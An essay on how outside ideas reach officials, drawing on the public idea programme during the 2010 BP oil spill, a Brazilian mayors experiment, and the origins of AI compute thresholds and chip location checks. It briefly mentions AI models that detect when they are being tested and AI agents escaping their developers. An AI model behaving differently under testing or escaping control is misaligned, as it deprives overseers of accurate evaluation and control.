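When a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the people running the response already had a system for evaluating unfamiliar products. Officials had begun developing it after a 1994 spill in Puerto Rico, where salesmen came to the command post with products they promised would fix everything. *During the Chaos of Oil Spills* (2016), published by the US ocean agency NOAA, recounts how a NOAA scientist suggested using the system after BP's commander complained that he couldn't keep up with the offers.

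The public eventually sent 123,000 ideas. About 80,000 were for stopping the leak, and there are no published stage-by-stage figures for those. The other 43,000 were for dealing with the spilled oil.

| Stage | Ideas | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 43,000 | – | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 470 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Formally evaluated or tested in the field | 100 | 21% | 0.23% |
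| Recommended for use | 45 | 45% | 0.10% |
| Used | About 30 | 67% | 0.07% |

The figures down to "recommended" come from slides by Cortez, a BP manager who helped run the programme, and the last one comes from NOAA, which may have counted differently. The California State Lands Commission's *Deepwater Horizon Response Alternative Response Technologies Evaluation System* (2018) gives an interim count with a similar success rate in field tests, with 23 ideas recommended and 33 rejected. Ideas that reached a field test therefore had a fair chance of being recommended, but the first screening eliminated nearly 99% of submissions.

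The first screening must have been quick. By late June BP was receiving 4,000 to 5,000 ideas a day and had about 40 people, mostly engineers, to sort them, according to Machine Design's *BP's other problem*. If each person worked eight hours a day, they had about four minutes per idea.

Nobody published the total hours spent, so this is a rough estimate. If the first reading took five minutes per idea, each of the 470 ideas that passed it took another four hours, and each of the 100 evaluations took 80 hours, the three stages took about 3,600, 1,900 and 8,000 hours, or 13,500 in all. That is 450 hours of expert time for each of the 30 ideas used, or about 11 weeks' work for one person. If the first reading took half an hour, it would be about 1,050 hours. A government that wants everything it receives read carefully therefore has to pay for a lot of engineers' time.

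The people who succeeded were often new to oil spills, but few were amateurs. *Alternative Response Technologies* (Cortez and Rowe, 2012) lists mostly companies among the successes, and several had adapted a machine from another industry. A machine for cleaning oil off floating barriers came from the car-wash business. A distributor in Illinois saw large sand cleaners on the news and suggested a smaller one for beaches that were hard to reach. Because a lawnmower company already made it, he didn't have to convince anyone that it could be built.

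Even large, well-funded proposals could fail. The owners of a supertanker called *A Whale* offered it as a skimmer, with slits in the bow to take in oily water, but it failed its test.

### What raised the yield

During the same spill, the U.S. Coast Guard ran a separate call for short technical papers on five named problems, such as detecting oil under water. It received 4,006 papers, according to its *Deepwater Horizon Response Interagency Alternative Technology Assessment Program* (2010). It sent 48 for evaluation and 199 for immediate consideration, a total of 6.2% of the papers. By comparison, 1.1% of the cleanup ideas sent to the open call passed its first screening.

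Naming the problems may not explain the whole difference, because the Coast Guard may have applied a lower standard, and having to write a paper probably put off people with only a passing thought. The slides also don't show how many of the 247 anyone used.

The Naval Consulting Board tried something similar by publishing bulletins on submarines and aeroplanes. Scott reports that the board then received fewer worthless ideas and that average quality rose slightly. He gives no figures, but he had little reason to understate what the board achieved. Britain's equivalent board also found that assigning scientists to specific problems worked better than waiting for suggestions from the public.

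A prize is another way to focus people on one problem. More than 350 teams entered a $1.4 million contest, launched during the spill, for better ways to clean oil off the sea surface, according to the White House's *Illinois Team Wins Prize Innovative Oil Spill Cleanup Technology* (2011). Federal spill specialists were among the judges, so entrants reached people who might one day use their ideas. The judges selected ten top proposals, but a contest always has winners, so we can't infer much from that number about how many entries were good.

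The boards differed on whether to explain rejections. The Naval Consulting Board gave specific reasons at first, then stopped because inventors wrote back to argue. Inventors who visited the office and talked to an examiner were more likely to accept that an idea was flawed. The oil-spill team let people track their submissions online and thought its feedback had earned submitters' trust.

### Are invention boards a good guide to AI policy?

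The boards' experience applies fairly well to technical work on AI. In 1917 inventors relied on censored newspapers and didn't know what the Navy had already tried. Owen, who is developing a way to spot models that detect when they are being tested, similarly lacks information about unreleased models. Scott thought getting information to inventors was the most important step, but he also saw that the enemy might get it. AI companies have a similar reason to keep the details of their safeguards private.

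The comparison works less well for Ruth's rule that companies report escaped AI agents within 72 hours. The Coast Guard could put a skimmer in the water and see whether it collected oil, but nobody can test a law that way before passing it. The navy and its inventors also wanted the same thing, while a company may fight a rule that costs it money. And a legislator can combine part of Ruth's idea with part of somebody else's, so there is no single moment when an official could count it as adopted.

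The one in 1,000 rate doesn't predict a careful researcher's chances, because the boards counted everyone who wrote in, including people who had spent ten minutes on the idea. A vetted paper that answers an open call is perhaps more like the 470 cleanup ideas that passed the first screening, about 6% of which were used. Even 6% may be too high for an idea for a law, because BP was desperate for answers and had the money to act on them.

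### What happens when a policymaker does see good evidence

Ideas may go unused because they never reach policymakers, or because policymakers who have the evidence ignore it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Research Affects Policy* with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian towns at a convention in 2016. They randomly chose 881 of the mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which several good studies had found to make people more likely to pay, and didn't invite the other 937.

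Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns and asked whether they sent reminders. In towns whose mayors hadn't been invited, 31.7% of respondents said yes. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised the chance of a yes by 10.3 percentage points.

The study compared all the mayors who were invited with all those who weren't, because the mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on new ideas than those who stayed away. It then scaled up the difference to allow for invited mayors who didn't attend. An invitation raised adoption by only about four percentage points, so it took roughly 25 invitations to change what one town did.

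The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials' answers gave almost the same estimate as the mayors' answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just trying to please the researchers.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for the findings of a study of early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for larger studies. Most moved their own estimates towards the results, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

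This is an encouraging sign that officials care about evidence, but reminder letters were an easy case because they are cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor can order them without asking anyone. Respected universities and an association the mayors trusted had organised the session. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. Ruth's rule needs a majority in Congress, and no convention organiser will vouch for her to an aide. The study gives her a reason to seek the meeting, but it would probably have a smaller effect than the mayors' session did.

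### Where three AI policy ideas came from

A compute threshold applies a rule to any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. In 2018 Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics initiative based at Harvard and MIT, argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware could give governments some control over AI. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors, suggested 10²⁶ operations as an example of a cutoff. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government.

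The order came less than four months after the paper and more than five years after Hwang's argument. The order doesn't credit anyone, so the paper may not have been the source. But Anderljung's co-authors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and all three companies were discussing safety commitments with the White House that summer, so plenty of people could have passed the idea on.

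President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and the EU have similar thresholds in law. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 partly because it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the 10²⁶ figure. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

Location checks on chips are meant to catch smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum described this kind of timing test in 1993. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne worked out how to use it for export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the think tank IAPS published in 2024.

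About a year later, in May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require such checks on exported AI chips. Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who had designed chips, helped lead the House version. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. Several Washington think tanks had been promoting security features on chips, so IAPS doesn't deserve all the credit. The bill hadn't become law by the end of 2025, though by then Nvidia had built software that let customers check where their chips were.

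The third idea came from Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral student at Harvard, who published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* on his own in March 2023. He proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether a developer had broken an agreed limit. Specialists in AI governance cite the paper often, but no government has announced such a requirement. The requirement would mean changing how chips work and, for an international agreement, persuading rival countries to accept inspections.

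Shavit had the least institutional support of these authors, but he still had a Harvard affiliation, and a few months later he was one of Anderljung's co-authors. All three histories begin with someone who had some institutional connection. They suggest that a proposal moves faster when an official can adopt it without redesigning anything, as with a number in a reporting rule.

### Why success stories mislead

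Successful ideas are easier to find than failed ones because a historian can trace them back from a law or bill. A failed idea usually leaves only an unanswered email, so most outsiders' papers that didn't influence policy would be almost impossible to find. Shavit's proposal is unusual among failures because specialists kept citing it.

This makes it easy to draw the wrong lesson from successes. Suppose 1,000 outsiders send proposals, 500 of them get a meeting with an official, and ten of those 500 succeed. Anyone who studied only those ten would conclude that they succeeded because they got a meeting. The meeting may well have been necessary, but 490 of the 500 people who got one still failed.

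Even an apparent success may be a coincidence. During the 2010 BP oil spill, a plumber named Joe Caldart phoned Robert Bea, an engineering professor at Berkeley and former Shell executive, with a sketch of a cap for the leaking well. Bea sent it to the Coast Guard, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP oil spill* (2010). Six weeks later, BP lowered a cap that closely resembled the sketch. Caldart said only that he had "submitted something that maybe helped", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Joe the Plumber (not that one) says he helped stop Gulf oil*.

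He was right to be cautious, because the public sent about 80,000 ideas for stopping the leak, and some were bound to look like whatever BP's engineers built. To show that Caldart's sketch made a difference, someone would need BP's design records from before and after it arrived.
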